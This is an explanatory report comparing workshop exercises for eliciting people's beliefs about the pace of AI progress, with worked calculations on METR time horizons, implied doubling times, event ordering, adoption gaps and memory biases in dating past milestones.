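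In Timelines, a design activity unrelated to ITCILO's exercise of the same name, technology professionals make up news stories. In the version that Everyday Ethics describes, they choose a product or system and list the people it could affect. They then invent headlines about it and take turns placing them on a large, shared triangular timeline, building stories as they go. Finally, they write social media posts as the people they listed and discuss what they noticed.

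The exercise is meant to get people talking about ethics, but invented headlines can also reveal assumptions about pace that dates alone would not. "First robot electrician passes inspection" and "Another council approves robot electricians" might both be dated 2034, but whoever wrote the second assumes that a council had already approved them. The headlines also suggest what people expect to seem normal, since news stories rarely cover things that no longer surprise anyone.

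None of the six steps requires participants to judge how likely a headline is, and because people take turns, each headline can be a reply to the last. Two participants could produce an alarming sequence that neither believes. A facilitator who wants to know what participants believe about pace should ask each writer, at the end, what year they actually expect to read their own headline.

*Timeline Collaboration*, a classroom assignment, comes closer to mixing past and future on one line. For *Timeline Collaboration*, each student posts three past events in the history of immersive technologies such as virtual reality, and three invented future events, to a timeline shared by the whole class. Classmates then comment on how likely the future events are. One example from 2019 runs:

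- 1838, stereoscopy
- 1929, a flight simulator
- 1968, the Sword of Damocles (an early head-mounted display)
- 2030, a virtual training platform for teachers
- 2035, a mathematics class inside a virtual game
- 2040, an AI system that interviews teachers for jobs

The three past events span 130 years, the three future ones span ten, and nothing falls between 1968 and 2030. Whoever made the timeline probably needed three future events for a class and spaced them five years apart. Read literally, though, the timeline implies that they think the technology did little for 62 years and is about to take off. A facilitator could find out which is true by asking them what happened in the 1990s.

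For the assignment, students also may not repeat a past event that a classmate has posted, and they invent their own future events. This gives the class a fuller timeline, but no two students date the same event.

### Starting from the future

Dave Snowden, a management consultant and researcher, designed an exercise called Future Backwards. Small groups first describe the present, then identify the event that most directly led to it, then the event before that, and so on as far back as they find useful. Next, they describe an impossibly good future and an impossibly bad one. They work backwards from each, event by event, until the story joins their timeline of the past. Finally, the groups look at each other's work.

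The join, where a group's imagined future branches off from the past, can fall well before the present. A group that places it there believes the future would be very different if something in the past had gone another way. If the planners' good future splits off at the release of ChatGPT, they think a recent decision mattered most. If it splits off in the 1980s, when, for example, the trade stopped training enough people, they see AI as a late development in a longer history. Comparing groups also shows which past events each of them left out.

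The events usually have no dates and the two futures are impossible by design, so nobody can score the results. People can also fill the line with events that are dramatic rather than important. If a group can only imagine more of the same, this exercise will probably loosen it up better than asking for a year would. But it is close to useless for measuring expected pace unless the facilitator adds dates afterwards.

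Backcasting, the more common way to work in this direction, starts from a described future, usually a desirable one, and works back to the steps that would lead to it. The UK's Government Office for Science has a detailed worksheet, *Backcasting* (2024). The organisers present a preferred future, and participants list how it differs from the present under political, economic, social, technological, legislative and environmental headings. They then build the timeline in reverse by asking what needed to happen, and what had to happen before that to make it possible.

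Participants mark the events that the future could not happen without, then stick a coloured dot on each to show whether they control it wholly, partly or not at all. They finish by discussing what to do next, including whom to influence over the events they don't control. The worksheet allows four and a half hours, but it gives an hour to listing the differences and schedules the next step 40 minutes after the listing starts, so closer to five hours would be safer.

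Suppose the planners choose a 2036 in which their graduates supervise wiring robots. Working back, they need a qualification for supervisors by 2034, approved robots to train on by 2032, and trials on building sites by 2029. That leaves three years to get from trials to approval, but one planner thinks inspectors will need eight. They are still disagreeing about pace, but now by discussing whether a plan is feasible, which some people find easier to argue about than an arbitrary date. If the dots show that all the events that set the speed are outside the planners' control, they should plan for a late arrival as well as an early one.

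Backcasting can't reveal when participants think the future will arrive, because the organisers or the group fixed that year at the start. Someone who privately expects wiring robots in 2060 will still produce a tidy timeline ending in 2036. According to the worksheet's guidance for facilitators, however, a group may conclude that the future it wants is out of reach, and this is a valid result.

### The RAND and Long Run Institute workshop

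On 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, tried backcasting on AI in a seven-hour meeting in Washington (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025, *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*). The twelve participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection to one of the two hosts.

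The organisers gave participants two happy scenarios for 2045. In Rising Choir, robots handle more than 95% of daily tasks, the world economy is twenty times larger, and people take part in decisions at every level through an AI system that gathers their opinions. In The Singularis, humans with and without AI enhancements live in harmony and work about ten hours a week. The organisers adapted the first scenario from a competition entry and wrote the second themselves.

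Two groups each took one scenario. Participants imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how AI had, to everyone's surprise, gone well. They had to say what the key actions between 2025 and 2030 were, how events unfolded afterwards, and what surprises had helped or got in the way. A professional journalist then interviewed a spokesperson from each group as though the book had just come out.

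Over lunch, historians presented three case studies, on technologies that displaced workers, investment booms and busts, and monopolies. The groups then revised their stories.

Rising Choir contains an assumption about pace that is easy to overlook. Its world economy grows twentyfold between 2024 and 2045, which is about 15% a year, compared with about 3% recently. That morning, the group objected that new technology hasn't always raised productivity and that retraining the workforce would be essential. The scenario also rules out AI with general human-level abilities, so all that growth would have to come from AI that falls short of that.

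Groups can use one of the case studies to check the timing. According to the handout, workers' wages took around 70 years to catch up with productivity during the Industrial Revolution, although it also mentions newer research suggesting that wages recovered sooner. If AI followed the slower pattern, most people would see the benefits in the 2090s. A group that disagreed with the comparison would have to say what makes AI different, and its reason would be an assumption about pace.

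Lempert and colleagues report that the groups spent the morning mostly criticising the scenarios and sketching fairly familiar routes to them, but took a broader view after lunch. For example, they discussed whether institutions designed in the twentieth century would need replacing. The organisers think the history helped by providing reference points and reminding people how different the past was from the present.

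That may be right, but the groups had already spent the morning on their objections and might have moved on after lunch anyway. The organisers say they made no formal evaluation. In the afternoon, the Rising Choir group argued that AI would be less transformational than some people expect, so the history did not simply make people expect more change. The published summaries of the groups' routes to 2045 also contain hardly any dates, so we can't tell from them how quickly anyone thought the steps would follow one another.

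The organisers would change four things. They would let participants write their own scenarios, even if that meant a second day, put more detail and data into the scenarios, and invite a wider range of people. They would also test whether the history makes a difference, using surveys before and after, analysis of what people say, and a comparison with workshops that don't use case studies. This last change seems the most valuable to methodologists but the least likely to happen, because it requires running the workshop several times.

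### Writing the future in stages

Eli Lifland and Charlie Griffin's workshop, mentioned in the first section, worked forwards instead. Participants wrote five-stage stories ending in superintelligence. Then, in groups of three, they said how each stage of a colleague's story would change their own forecast dates. Lifland and Griffin also asked them how each stage would change their probability of humans losing power to AI and their probability of a good future.

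Suppose two people both expect superintelligence around 2050. If they put their dates on a wall of cards, they would appear to agree. Suppose they instead read a story in which AI systems run a small firm's accounts unaided by 2028 and do most of the research at an AI company by 2031. The first person says the accounting wouldn't change her date, but the research would bring it forward to 2036. The second says neither would change his date much, because he thinks the obstacle is building enough computer chips and power stations.

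An unchanged date needs a follow-up question, because it could mean either that the reader considers the stage irrelevant or that she had already allowed for it happening by then. The variant is still easy to add to any timeline exercise. The course planners could choose one card, suppose it comes true next year, and ask everyone which other cards they would move.

Twenty-three people filled in the feedback survey, and nearly all said the workshop had been a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop was mostly useful for getting people to do something they had already been meaning to do. The participants' satisfaction doesn't show that anyone's predicted dates improved, or even changed.

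This raises a doubt about the format, since discussion is supposed to bring out the assumptions. People may discover more by trying to write down how stage three leads to stage four than by hearing someone else's version. The organisers suggested that a workshop with much more writing and less talk might work better.

The five-stage format itself assumes that superintelligence will arrive, because the story has to end with it. A person who doubts this must either write a story they don't believe or stretch the last stage over a very long time.

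Romeo Dean and a co-organiser later ran a version for a student AI safety group. Students read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. The organisers no longer asked participants to give probabilities about one another's stories, and they considered this change an improvement. Instead, students forecast what the results on seven AI benchmarks would be on 31 January 2025. These included GPQA (a set of very hard science questions), SWE-bench (which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software), and the rankings on a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

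In a benchmark forecast, participants estimate how far AI will have got by a given date, whereas with cards they estimate when a given event will happen. The great advantage of a benchmark forecast is that participants know when they will be able to check it. A student whose forecasts were far too low on all seven would have good reason to reconsider the later stages of her story. However, the students used private questions on Metaculus, so outsiders can't look up how their forecasts turned out.

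The organisers said afterwards that seven benchmarks were too many, and that they should have used about three or given people much more time. This matters when choosing cards for a 90-minute session, because forecasting a test score properly means finding out what the test is and how AI systems have done on it so far.

### When the organisers set the pace

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, ran a world-building contest in 2022 that fixed much more in advance. Entrants described a hopeful world in 2045, with stories and a timeline listing events for every year until then. The rules required artificial general intelligence to have existed for at least five years by 2045, so every entrant had to have it arrive by 2040, whatever they believed.

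Writing a timeline year by year forces people to be specific. It is easy to say that AI transforms medicine between 2030 and 2045, and much harder to say what happens in 2033. Someone who can't fill in 2033 may find that they were relying on a jump they hadn't noticed. But the format also discourages empty years. A person who expects a decade of stagnation followed by a sudden breakthrough would have to invent ten years of minor news. The finished timeline would then make progress look steadier than its author expects, so an entry for a particular year, such as 2040, shouldn't be read as a forecast.

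Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, builds the pace of AI progress into its rules. Participants play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. As the rounds move into the future and the technology advances, they decide how to spend their resources, whom to cooperate with and what to do about safety. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

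They say the game models progress continuing at a similar or faster pace than in recent years, so players can't express an expectation of slower progress, as they could by writing 2060 on a card. They reveal how they think people and institutions behave when AI advances that fast. In the games, government policy tended to be slow and to react to events rather than anticipate them. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Disruptions to the computer chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

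The evidence for these patterns is what three senior facilitators recalled in a structured interview process led by an outside specialist. The facilitators also helped write the paper. A pattern that recurs across games could come from how people think or from how the rules work, so these patterns should not be treated as findings about the world. For example, a chip shortage never stops AI in the games, but that may be because a game about reaching advanced AI would not be much fun if a shortage could end it.

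The facilitators' remarks about their own reactions are more revealing about pace. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had spent years simulating continued rapid progress, but they write that even after several years of such progress in reality, they often found it difficult to accept what more of it would mean. When a product with such advances appeared with little warning, their intuitive reactions weren't ready, although they say they could then reason their way to an updated view. So a person can work with a fast timeline and not quite believe it, which is a reason to ask players for their own dates separately. A facilitator could collect these dates before the first round, put them away, and compare them with the game's calendar at the end. Players would then have a difference to discuss that they wouldn't get from the game alone.

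### The variants compared

| Variant | Direction of travel | Who supplies the events | Can anyone score the dates? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical Scan | Recent past only | Participants | Yes, but the group has already agreed on them | How people divide the past into periods |
| Future Search | Past, then present, then future | Participants | Past dates only | The gap between AI in the world and AI in one's own work |
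| 1964 Delphi study | Forward | Expert panels, with researchers editing the wording | Yes, if the wording is clear enough | Expected dates, and how doubt grows with distance |
| Multi-Lifespan Timeline | A century back and a century forward | Participants | Past dates, and few of the future ones in participants' lifetimes | The expected lag between technology and society |
| Invented headlines | Forward | Participants, taking turns | Only if the facilitator adds years and tests | What people expect to become ordinary |
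| Classroom timeline | Past and future on one line | Each student separately | Past dates, but the future events are loosely worded | How closely a person spaces future events |
| Future Backwards | Back from the present, then back from two extreme futures | Participants | No | Which events people think decided the present |
| Backcasting | Back from a desired future | Organisers or the group choose the future, and participants supply the steps | Intermediate steps only, if they have dates | What depends on what, and who controls it |
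| Five-stage scenarios | Forward to superintelligence | Each writer | Partly, and benchmark forecasts fully | Which events would change a person's dates |
| Year-by-year world-building | Forward to a fixed year | Organisers fix the end, and entrants fill the years | The early years, though the rules constrain them | Whether a person can say how one year leads to the next |
| Intelligence Rising | Forward in rounds | The rules and the players | No, because the pace belongs to the game | How fast people think institutions respond |

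## How can a belief about pace be read from the placements?

After a session, the facilitator has a sheet of dates. Four calculations can turn these dates into statements about pace: how far participants misjudged the past, how fast AI would have to improve to meet their future dates, which events they expect first, and how long they think adoption lags behind capability. These calculations are simple spreadsheet arithmetic and haven't been validated as a test of what someone believes, so the results work best as questions to ask the group. The participants and placements below are invented unless otherwise noted.

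### Errors about the past

The error on a past milestone is the placed date minus the true date:

- e = p − t

A positive error means the person remembers the event as more recent than it was. Suppose twelve people each date five past milestones, and the facilitator takes the median date for each milestone.

| Past milestone | True year (t) | Group median, invented (p) | Error (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
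| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 1997 | 2001 | +4 |
| AlexNet wins an image-recognition contest | 2012 | 2013 | +1 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 2016 | 2016 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-3 | 2020 | 2019 | −1 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 2022 | 2021 | −1 |

The average error is only 0.6 years, which looks impressive. But the group put the oldest events too late and the newest too early, and the average partly cancels these out. The slope of the placed dates on the true dates picks up the pattern. It is the number of years the group moves along the line for each year that really passed:

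- b = Σ(t − t̄)(p − p̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t̄ is the mean true year and p̄ is the mean placed year. For each event, the facilitator subtracts t̄ from the true year and p̄ from the placed year, then multiplies the two differences. The slope is the sum of these products divided by the sum of the squared differences for the true years. A spreadsheet's SLOPE function does this calculation. For this group, the slope is 313.0 / 395.2, or about 0.79.

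A slope of 1 means the group spaced the events correctly, even if it placed every event three years late. With a slope of 0.79, the group has compressed 25 years of AI history into 20.

A single card can change the slope a lot. If the group had put Deep Blue in 1997 and made the same errors elsewhere, the slope would have been 0.96. Here the other four milestones alone also give 0.79, so the compression doesn't depend on Deep Blue, but the facilitator should check whether one card accounts for the result.

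A group that places past events too close together remembers AI as having moved faster than it did, as did the course planner who put AlphaGo in 2019. These twelve people left five years between AlphaGo and ChatGPT, 20 months less than the actual gap, so they may expect another change of that size 20 months too soon.

But a low slope may only mean that people don't know the dates. Someone who writes 2014 on every card because he doesn't know the dates has a slope of zero, but he doesn't think every event happened that year. People also misdate events for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

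The link between errors about the past and beliefs about the future is therefore a hypothesis, and it would be a mistake to use anyone's slope to "correct" their date for the wiring robot. A facilitator can check whether the people with the lowest slopes also gave the earliest future dates. But with only twelve people, the correlation would have to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so the facilitator would probably miss a weaker link.

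### The doubling time implied by a future date

This calculation needs a card about the length of task that AI can do, such as "an AI system has a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 160 hours", which is about a month of full-time work. The implied doubling time is the number of months until the placed date, divided by the number of doublings needed to get there:

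- D = m / log₂(H₁ / H₀)

H₀ is the present time horizon, H₁ is the horizon on the card, and m is the number of months from the present measurement to the placed date. The logarithm counts doublings. For example, log₂ 8 is 3 because doubling 1 three times gives 8.

Suppose the group starts from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, and the card requires a tenfold increase, or 3.32 doublings. One participant writes January 2028, which is 22 months after the start and implies a doubling time of 22 / 3.32, or about 6.6 months. Another writes January 2031, which is 58 months after the start and implies a doubling time of about 17.5 months.

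### How METR measures the time horizon

The 16-hour figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has a set of self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of these tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

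Finally, they fit a curve to the results. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

- P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works, and METR says models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

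To find the task length at which a model starts failing half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and had estimated the length of the rest. It says that no task was over 30 hours long. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it therefore warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's horizon was at least 16 hours, but METR couldn't tell from these tasks how much longer it was.

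The measurement was already very uncertain for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon was about 12 hours, but METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut the 12 hours to about seven, and that most other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models. A facilitator should therefore treat 16 hours as a convenient starting point that could be wrong in either direction.

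METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

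### Comparing a placement with the trend

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR put it at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. METR later corrected a mistake that had raised recent horizons by up to 20%, but the correction hardly changed the longer trends. Poleg's chart of METR's results up to April 2026 shows a doubling time of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

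The table shows the date each trend implies for the 160-hour card, starting from 16 hours in March 2026, alongside the two invented placements.

| Trend or placement | Months per doubling | AI reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2024 | 2.9 | Around the start of 2027 |
| November 2026 figure, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 | March 2027 |
| METR, models since 2023 | 4.3 | Spring 2027 |
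| METR, models since 2019 | 6.4 | Around the end of 2027 |
| First participant (invented) | 6.6 | January 2028 |
| Second participant (invented) | 17.5 | January 2031 |

The date January 2028 implies that AI progress will slow to about its average pace since 2019, though the woman who wrote it may think of herself as expecting fast progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, made a respectable case for a slowdown. It argued that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and that this growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the November figure, so the slowdown hadn't shown up by then.

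The man who wrote January 2031 implied a doubling time almost three times as long as that of METR's slowest trend. The facilitator should ask what starting point he used and what he pictured before concluding that he expects AI to stall.

The implied doubling time depends heavily on the starting point. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, 2.3 doublings remain and a date of January 2028 implies 9.5 months for each. If it was 8 hours, the same date implies 5.1 months. A group that meets after the November update can start from a horizon of one 40-hour working week in September 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out Astra. That leaves two doublings, so the two participants' dates imply doubling times of 8 and 26 months. It would be wrong to calculate a doubling time from the 16-hour and 40-hour figures themselves, because one is a lower bound and they come from different sets of tasks.

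The pace implied by a placement also depends on the success rate the participant has in mind. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and doesn't show whether an AI is reliable. Under METR's formula, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview as four hours. Going from four hours to 160 takes 5.3 doublings, so if the woman was picturing an AI that succeeds four times out of five, January 2028 implies about 4.1 months per doubling. That is close to METR's trend since 2023, so under this reading her placement doesn't imply a slowdown.

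The man may have been thinking about real work rather than test tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too contrived to tell us much about automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The improvement is rapid, but the October rate suggests that the agents succeed half the time at tasks of two or three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data, with his own adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes.

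If the man starts from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, he needs 9.2 doublings to reach 160 hours by January 2031. That is one every 5.5 months, faster than METR's trend since 2019. He could therefore expect rapid progress and think AI has much further to go, even though his date looked like a prediction of stagnation.

### Agreeing on pace, but not on dates

Two forecasters can hold similar beliefs about pace and still place the same milestone two years apart. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland thought every 4.5 months, but Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's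 was mid-2030.

Kokotajlo had also recently lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the pace he expected. Someone who saw only his new date could have attributed those six months to a belief in faster progress.

The formula also assumes a steady pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In a note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) says there is a good argument that growth will eventually outpace any fixed doubling time. An implied doubling time is therefore an average over the whole period, and two people with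 the same average may expect very different progress next year.

This calculation also doesn't suit the planners' robot cards, because a software trend isn't a sound basis for estimating when a robot will wire a house. METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and it estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

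### The order of events

People who disagree about dates may still agree about what comes first. To compare two people's sequences, the facilitator takes every possible pair of events and counts the pairs that they put in opposite order:

- share in opposite order = d / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here d is the number of opposite pairs and n is the number of events. The planners' five future cards make ten pairs. These are three invented participants' dates for them:

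| Future event | Electrician | Joiner | Course planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model beats a top grandmaster | 2027 | 2028 | 2027 |
| A robot makes coffee in a strange house | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| AI produces an article for a leading journal | 2029 | 2032 | 2028 |
| A robot wires a new house | 2031 | 2036 | 2040 |
| AI produces half of leading journals' articles | 2034 | 2042 | 2031 |

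The electrician and the joiner disagree about every date but put the events in the same order. Each of the joiner's dates is exactly twice as far from 2026 as the electrician's. They seem to expect AI to develop in the same way, but the joiner expects it to happen at half the speed. The facilitator could ask them what makes AI progress fast or slow in general.

The course planner and the electrician put the grandmaster in the same year. But they order three of the ten pairs of events differently: coffee and the first article, coffee and half of the articles, and wiring and half of the articles. In each pair, the planner puts the journal event before the robot event. She thinks progress is slow in robotics, but not in AI generally. Asking her why manual work is harder than writing would be more useful than asking about the pace of AI.

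Small differences can make the count misleading. The electrician put coffee and the first article only a year apart, and might reverse their order on another day. If the facilitator counts only pairs that both people placed at least two years apart, two opposite pairs remain. Events with the same date have no order, so the facilitator should leave them out and say how many there were.

Five cards are also too few for much precision. If two people shuffled the cards at random, they would put three or fewer pairs in opposite order about 24% of the time, so a count of three doesn't show that the planner and the electrician largely agree. The identical orders are stronger evidence of agreement, since random shuffling would produce them only once in 120 tries. A match is a little easier than that, though, because the card for the first AI article has to come before the card for half of the articles.

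### The gap between capability and adoption

The adoption gap is the adoption date minus the capability date:

- g = a − c

In the same invented table, the electrician leaves five years between the first AI article in a leading journal and AI producing half of the articles, the joiner leaves ten, and the course planner leaves three. The course planner therefore expects journals to change fastest, despite expecting robots latest. A short gap reflects a belief that institutions change quickly, which someone can hold while doubting the technology.

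In *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does at least half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten.

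His ten years come from a comparison with personal computers, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He thinks AI has spread faster so far. The gap could be shorter than ten years because AI could install itself, for example by acting as a company's IT department. It could also be longer because of regulation, which accounts for almost all of his probability of a gap over ten years. A participant who gave the same ten years because managers are cautious would be making a different assumption. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* takes roughly that view, arguing that Mythos Preview's record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over the work.

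Alexander also expects a median of four years between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Since that is shorter than the ten years for adoption, he expects superhuman AI in most cases to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. A group that asked only about adoption would miss this, because someone who wrote 2044 for adoption could expect either very little or a great deal of change before then.

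The median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians, so adding Alexander's two medians to get 2044 doesn't show when he expects widespread adoption. For a simplified, invented example, suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2034 or 2045, and that the gap is equally likely to be 3, 10 or 30 years whatever the arrival date. The nine possible adoption dates run from 2030 to 2075, and the middle one is 2048, which is later than 2044 because of the long gaps.

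The same problem affects groups. Suppose three people give capability dates of 2028, 2032 and 2040 and, in the same order, adoption dates of 2050, 2034 and 2041. The median dates are 2032 and 2041, nine years apart. But the individual gaps are 22, 2 and 1 years, so the median gap is two years. The facilitator should work out each person's gap first and then take the median of those gaps.

Cards based on Alexander's definitions can give a misleading gap between capability and adoption, because his capability test covers 90% of jobs and his adoption test covers half. An AI that could do only 60% of jobs might be doing half of all jobs before any AI could do 90%, which would make the gap negative. For the gap to measure only how fast people adopt AI, both cards should describe the same work.

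### Two camps and one median

Suppose twelve people date the wiring robot 2029, 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2031, 2044, 2044, 2045, 2045, 2046 and 2046. With an even number of people, the median is halfway between the two middle dates, 2031 and 2044, which is the middle of 2037. Nobody wrote a date within six years of that, so everyone in the room would think it wrong to plan the course around 2037.

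A small group's median is also even less stable than usual when the group splits into two camps. If one of the people who wrote 2031 changes her answer to 2045, the median jumps to 2044. A facilitator who compared only the medians from the two rounds would report a shift of more than six years, although only one of the twelve participants had changed her answer.

The spread of the dates doesn't show whether they form two clusters, since dates scattered evenly between the late 2020s and the late 2040s could have much the same spread. The simplest way to check is to plot every date as a dot. If there are two clusters, the facilitator should report both, with the number of people in each ("six people around 2030, six around 2045"), and ask someone from each what they pictured, since the two groups may have dated different events.

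### "Never" answers

Leaving out "never" answers makes the group seem to expect faster progress than it does. Suppose eight people write 2030, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2036, 2038, 2040 and 2044, and another four put their 50% mark in the "never" box. The median of the eight dates is halfway between 2035 and 2036. If the facilitator instead counts each "never" as later than any date, the middle two of the twelve answers are 2038 and 2040, and the median is 2039. If seven of the twelve had answered "never", the median would be "never", and the facilitator should report that instead of making up a year.

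The same rule works for order, so "never" comes after every dated event and two "nevers" tie. An implied doubling time can't be calculated for someone who thinks the horizon will never reach 160 hours. An adoption gap has no end for someone who thinks AI will be able to do the work but will never be widely used for it, and it is undefined for someone who thinks AI will never be able to do the work. The facilitator should count the people in these cases separately. "Never" can also mean "I don't accept the question", so it helps to ask participants what they meant.

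Answers in the "after the end of the line" box can be included in the median in the same way, but they are much less extreme than answers of "impossible". Someone who thinks a robot will wire a house in 2050 should be counted separately from someone who thinks it is impossible.

### What twelve people can say about anyone else

A manager can't learn what electricians in general think about AI from a workshop of twelve. Even twelve electricians drawn at random from the whole trade would leave a lot of uncertainty. The range from their third-earliest to their third-latest answer would have about a 96% chance of containing the trade's median. In the group with two camps, that range is 2030 to 2045, so she couldn't tell which camp the typical electrician is in even if the group were a random sample.

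Percentages from so small a group are also unreliable. If three of the twelve expect the robot before 2030, the group might report that 25% expect it, but the 95% interval for the whole trade would run from about 5% to 57%. A random sample of twelve would also have a 7% chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by one electrician in five.

Those figures apply to a random sample, which workshops rarely have. People come because they are interested in AI, know the organiser, or were sent by their boss, and no formula can correct for that. After the discussion, their answers also depend on what they have heard from one another, so twelve second-round dates contain less independent information than twelve first-round ones.

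The five course planners don't need a random sample to find out that they disagree with each other. A group should report its result as "seven of the twelve people in the room" rather than "58% of people in construction", which would require a survey.

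## What distorts where people put events?

A bigger group gives a steadier median, but the median will still be wrong if most people err in the same direction. For cards that describe past events, the most likely cause of this shared error is memory.

### Dating the past

People mostly work out when something happened from other things they remember. A course planner might recall that AlphaGo won while she was still in her old job, which narrows the date to the eight years she spent there. People don't seem to store a date with each memory. Friedman (1993) reviewed the research in *Memory for the time of past events* and argued against the common intuition that chronology is a basic property of memory.

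One distortion is telescoping, the error of remembering an event as more recent, or more remote, than it was. Janssen, Chessa and Murre (2006), in *Memory for time*, tested it with four sets of instructions. Participants gave calendar dates, such as "July 2004", in one condition, said how long ago something happened, such as "3 weeks ago", in another, and chose between the formats in the other two. They placed recent news slightly too early and remote news much too late. According to the passage quoted in Wikenigma's *Telescoping effect*, they made almost no errors about the last 100 days, but dated events from 100 to 1,000 days before too early.

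All five past milestones on the planners' cards happened before January 2024, which is 1,000 days before October 2026. If people misdate technologies the way they misdate news, the planners will tend to place the oldest milestones later than they happened. That people do so is an inference. No card could show the opposite error, placing a recent event too early, so the facilitator would need to add a milestone from 2024 or 2025.

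The two errors have opposite effects on how fast AI seems to have moved. Using the error from the previous section (placed date minus true date):

- remembered gap = true gap + error on the later event − error on the earlier event

Suppose a planner places AlphaGo two years too late, in March 2018, and a milestone from April 2025 six months too early, in October 2024. The two events were 109 months apart, but she places them 79 months apart, so progress between them looks faster than it was. The time from the second milestone to October 2026 grows from 18 months to 24, so progress since then looks slower. Because she misremembered two dates, she may tell the group that AI advanced quickly and has recently slowed down.

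People can also report too many recent events even when their memory for dates is unbiased. *Telescoping is not time compression* (1989) proposes a model in which people's errors are as likely to be early as late, but get bigger for older events. When asked about a recent period, people mistakenly include some older events, but there are no future events for them to include by mistake. In one experiment, psychologists tried to date talks from the previous two years, and their errors were indeed bigger for older talks.

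The left-hand end of a printed line can cause a similar distortion. If the planners' line starts in 1996, someone who is unsure about Deep Blue's win in 1997 can put it at most a year too early, but could easily put it ten years too late. Twelve people making honest guesses would average too late, and the slope calculated in the previous section would be below 1. The facilitator could mistake this for a belief that AI has moved fast. Starting the line in the 1980s or collecting the dates before anyone sees the line would help, though both fixes are untested.

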